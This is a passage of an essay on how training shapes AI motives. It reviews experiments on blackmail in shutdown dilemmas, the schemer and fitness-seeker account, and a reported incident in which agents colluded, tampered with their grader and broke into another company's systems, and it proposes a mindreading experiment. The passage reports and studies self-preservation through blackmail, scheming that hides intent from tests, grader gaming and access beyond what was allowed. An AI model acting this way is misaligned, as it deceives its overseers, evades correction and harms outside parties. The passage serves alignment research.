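Framing can also affect whether good behaviour spreads. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's models could achieve a goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, an AI learns that its owners are about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. To blackmail him, the AI has to realise what he wants to keep secret and what he would do to protect it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong action in 22 per cent of cases, averaged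 over three such dilemmas.

The researchers tried several kinds of fine-tuning:

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Wrong actions afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of this kind | About 1% |
| An AI gives users advice about their own dilemmas, first version | 19% |
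| The same advice, after Claude had revised it to fit Anthropic's principles | About 1% |

In the first two sets of examples about similar dilemmas, the AI always made the right choice, but the set that included reasons had a much larger effect. The revised advice achieved the same result as the largest set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although in these examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

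Reasons may not be the only important difference between these sets. Claude probably improved the answers in other ways when it revised the advice, and a model might learn to produce admirable reasoning that doesn't guide what it does. But the model took fewer wrong actions, so more than the style of its answers changed. The AI in both sets made the right choice in similar dilemmas, so what a model learns to do is not enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

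Kutasov and colleagues also tried putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training. They report that this lowered the rate of wrong actions further. This is the reverse of inoculation, and the same explanation fits. Good behaviour is surprising after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it.

Earlier training can have a similar influence. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their earlier documents differed, because the documents helped to determine how each model generalised from the examples.

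Giving a model a good motive is still difficult. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests that resembled the dilemmas Anthropic had trained it on. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

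Being able to identify harm does not reliably prevent a model from causing it either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a security test for the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The Anthropic model they studied often attacked targets even in situations where it answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

### Which motives training favours

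*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of how training could produce motives. It defines a *cognitive pattern* as any computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns a reward, training strengthens the pattern, and it will have more influence on what the robot does next time.

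A motive here is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will bring about a certain result. Training favours a motive if the resulting actions cause training to strengthen that motive. This can happen even if the motive differs from what the developers wanted, as long as it produces behaviour that they reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could do this equally well. A *fitness-seeker* wants a high reward, or something closely tied to it, such as being the version that the company keeps. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and seeks a high reward only because this will help it gain influence later. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives and habits that together happen to earn a high reward. The sofa seller could be any of these:

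| Kind of motive | Why it sells sofas in training | What it might do when answering questions about deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Sales earn reward | Look for whatever the company seems to be measuring now |
| Schemer | Good sales figures keep it in use | Behave well until it has a chance to gain power |
| Kludge | It has learned to mention discounts and ignore useful mistakes | Depends on which habits the conversation sets off |

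All three would sell equally well, so the company could not use sales to tell them apart. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that much the same behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment".

The company might have hoped for another motive, which is to sell sofas honestly. The trouble is that honesty may earn less. Suppose that 20 out of 100 customers will buy a sofa whatever the model says, and five more will buy one only if they go on believing that delivery is free. An honest model makes 20 sales and one that keeps quiet makes 25. Now suppose the company reviews some conversations and deducts four points for each misled customer it finds. If it finds a share *q* of them, the quiet model can expect to score

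25 − (5 × 4 × *q*) = 25 − 20*q*

Honesty earns more reward only if *q* is greater than a quarter. If *q* is lower, training favours keeping quiet, even if everyone at the company would be appalled to find out.

But training can strengthen only the behavior a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish training without discovering tricks that would have earned them more reward, and so stay closer to what they learned from human text. If the sofa seller always corrects customers' mistakes from the start, training may never reward it for keeping quiet. This is one way the dispositions a model gets from pretraining can protect it from a badly chosen reward.

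The variety of training should also affect how general a model's motives are. A model trained only to sell sofas is likely to acquire a salesman's habits about discounts and delivery charges. Those habits wouldn't help it negotiate a treaty, but a general desire to do well would help with both tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect very varied training, such as competing in thousands of different contests, to favour general motives like a motive to win. They expect training with only a few kinds of reward to leave a kludge of narrower motives.

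Researchers disagree about which general motive is most likely. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that vastly more long-term goals would make a model scheme than there are ways to be a fitness-seeker, which is a reason to expect schemers. A reader of their post objects that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which ones a neural network tends to learn. That seems right, since there are also vastly more complicated rules than simple ones, yet the small networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments tended to learn simple ones. Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out how a reward now will serve its plans later.

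Tests before release add another kind of selection. In what some researchers call an *honest test*, developers offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, and give the reward if it accepts. A model that seeks only reward should accept. A capable schemer should refuse, because accepting would reveal a tendency that the developers would try to remove. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave the schemers, unless developers could recognise the schemers in some other way.

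An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. According to Brennan and colleagues, the company gave about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. We would expect this from fitness-seekers, but agents that habitually probe any test might have done the same. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident does not establish how the agents came to behave as they did.

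The behavioral selection model is better at listing possible motives than at choosing between them. Mallen and Shlegeris define motives so broadly that some combination of them could describe anything an AI does. To test the account, researchers would have to predict which motive a given kind of training should produce, then look for it in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the account leaves out AI systems' own reflection on what they want, which may turn out to be the main influence on their motives. Much human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and AI systems that remember more and communicate more with one another may also develop motives after training.

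Even so, the account helps to explain the experiments. Developers reward behaviour, and more than one motive can produce the same behaviour. The motive a model develops therefore depends on other things, including what it learned earlier, what explanation came with the examples, and how varied the training was.

### An experiment on mindreading itself

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution with cooperation in place of rivalry, but they can train the same language model twice, once for each purpose. The experiments on insecure code, audiences and blackmail did not vary the purpose of mindreading while keeping its accuracy the same. Ding and colleagues' study of three-year-olds did not vary the purpose either, because all the children who were taught about minds received much the same lessons and the game rewarded only deception.

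A more direct experiment would start with many copies of one model and a simple game. The model sees which of several boxes another player can look into, then puts a token in one of them. Some copies play as partners and score when the other player finds the token, while others play as rivals and score when the other player does not. Both groups have the same boxes and players and must make the same inference about what the other player can see, much as in Grueneisen and colleagues' study of apes and children. A third group never plays for points and only learns to say where the other player will look. A fourth gets the same amount of training on puzzles that do not involve people.

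The players should not exchange messages. If rivals could talk, training might reward them for lying, and any later dishonesty could come from that practice rather than from using mindreading against someone.

The copies that play as partners, play as rivals, or predict where players will look must also end up equally good at mindreading. This may take some care, because competition rewarded more layers of thought about other minds than coordination did in Devaine and colleagues' simulations. The researchers could test all the copies on a separate set of questions about what people see, know and believe, including what one person thinks another thinks, and then compare only copies with similar scores at each level of difficulty.

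The neutral tests would come next. In one, a woman asks for help with a packing list and mentions that her train leaves at nine, but the ticket she has pasted into the conversation is for half past eight. She has not asked about the train, and the model gains nothing by correcting her. In another, the model passes offers between the buyer and seller of a bicycle, and the buyer has misunderstood what is included. The researchers would separately check whether the model had noticed each mistake, so that they do not confuse a failure of mindreading with a lack of interest in helping.

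Suppose that the copies which trained on puzzles tell the woman about her train 70 per cent of the time. The other groups might then do any of the following:

| Rivals | Partners | Predicting for no points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The training made no difference |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | Rivalry left a bias |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | Partnership left a bias |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Playing for points made the model less helpful, whoever it played with |
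| 90% | 90% | 90% | Practice at mindreading made the model more helpful, whatever its purpose |

We could misread some of these results without the groups that did not play for points. If we saw only that rivals told her 50 per cent of the time and partners 70 per cent, we would not know whether rivalry had made the model less likely to tell her or partnership had made it more likely.

A gap between rivals and partners would be evidence of at most a default bias. To look for a limit, the researchers could ask the rivals to help someone in a new game, and ask the partners to compete. They could also give every copy the same short training in ordinary helpfulness and measure how quickly the gap closed. If Brennan and colleagues' model of learning applies, the gap should close more slowly in copies that had played more games.

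Another variation, based on inoculation, could train half of the rivals with an instruction explaining that the other player has agreed to a contest and enjoys it. If these copies were as helpful afterwards as the partners, while the other rivals were not, then the model's understanding of the contest would matter, not just its practice at mindreading against an opponent.

The researchers would need to train many copies of each kind, because a thousand test conversations with one trained copy might only reveal an accident of how that copy learned. Tice and colleagues trained each version of their model once, so their most surprising result is hard to interpret.

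The models' written reasoning might suggest why they mentioned the train or kept quiet, but it could not be the only evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers could also compare the internal activity of rivals and partners when each notices someone's mistake.

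The main weakness of this design is that hiding tokens in boxes is so unlike helping someone catch a train. If the groups behaved alike, the game might simply have been too artificial to affect anything else. The researchers could make it more realistic by having the copies negotiate in words, under a rule against false statements. But a rival could still gain by letting the other side stay mistaken, so the rival would be practising the same silence that the neutral tests are meant to detect.
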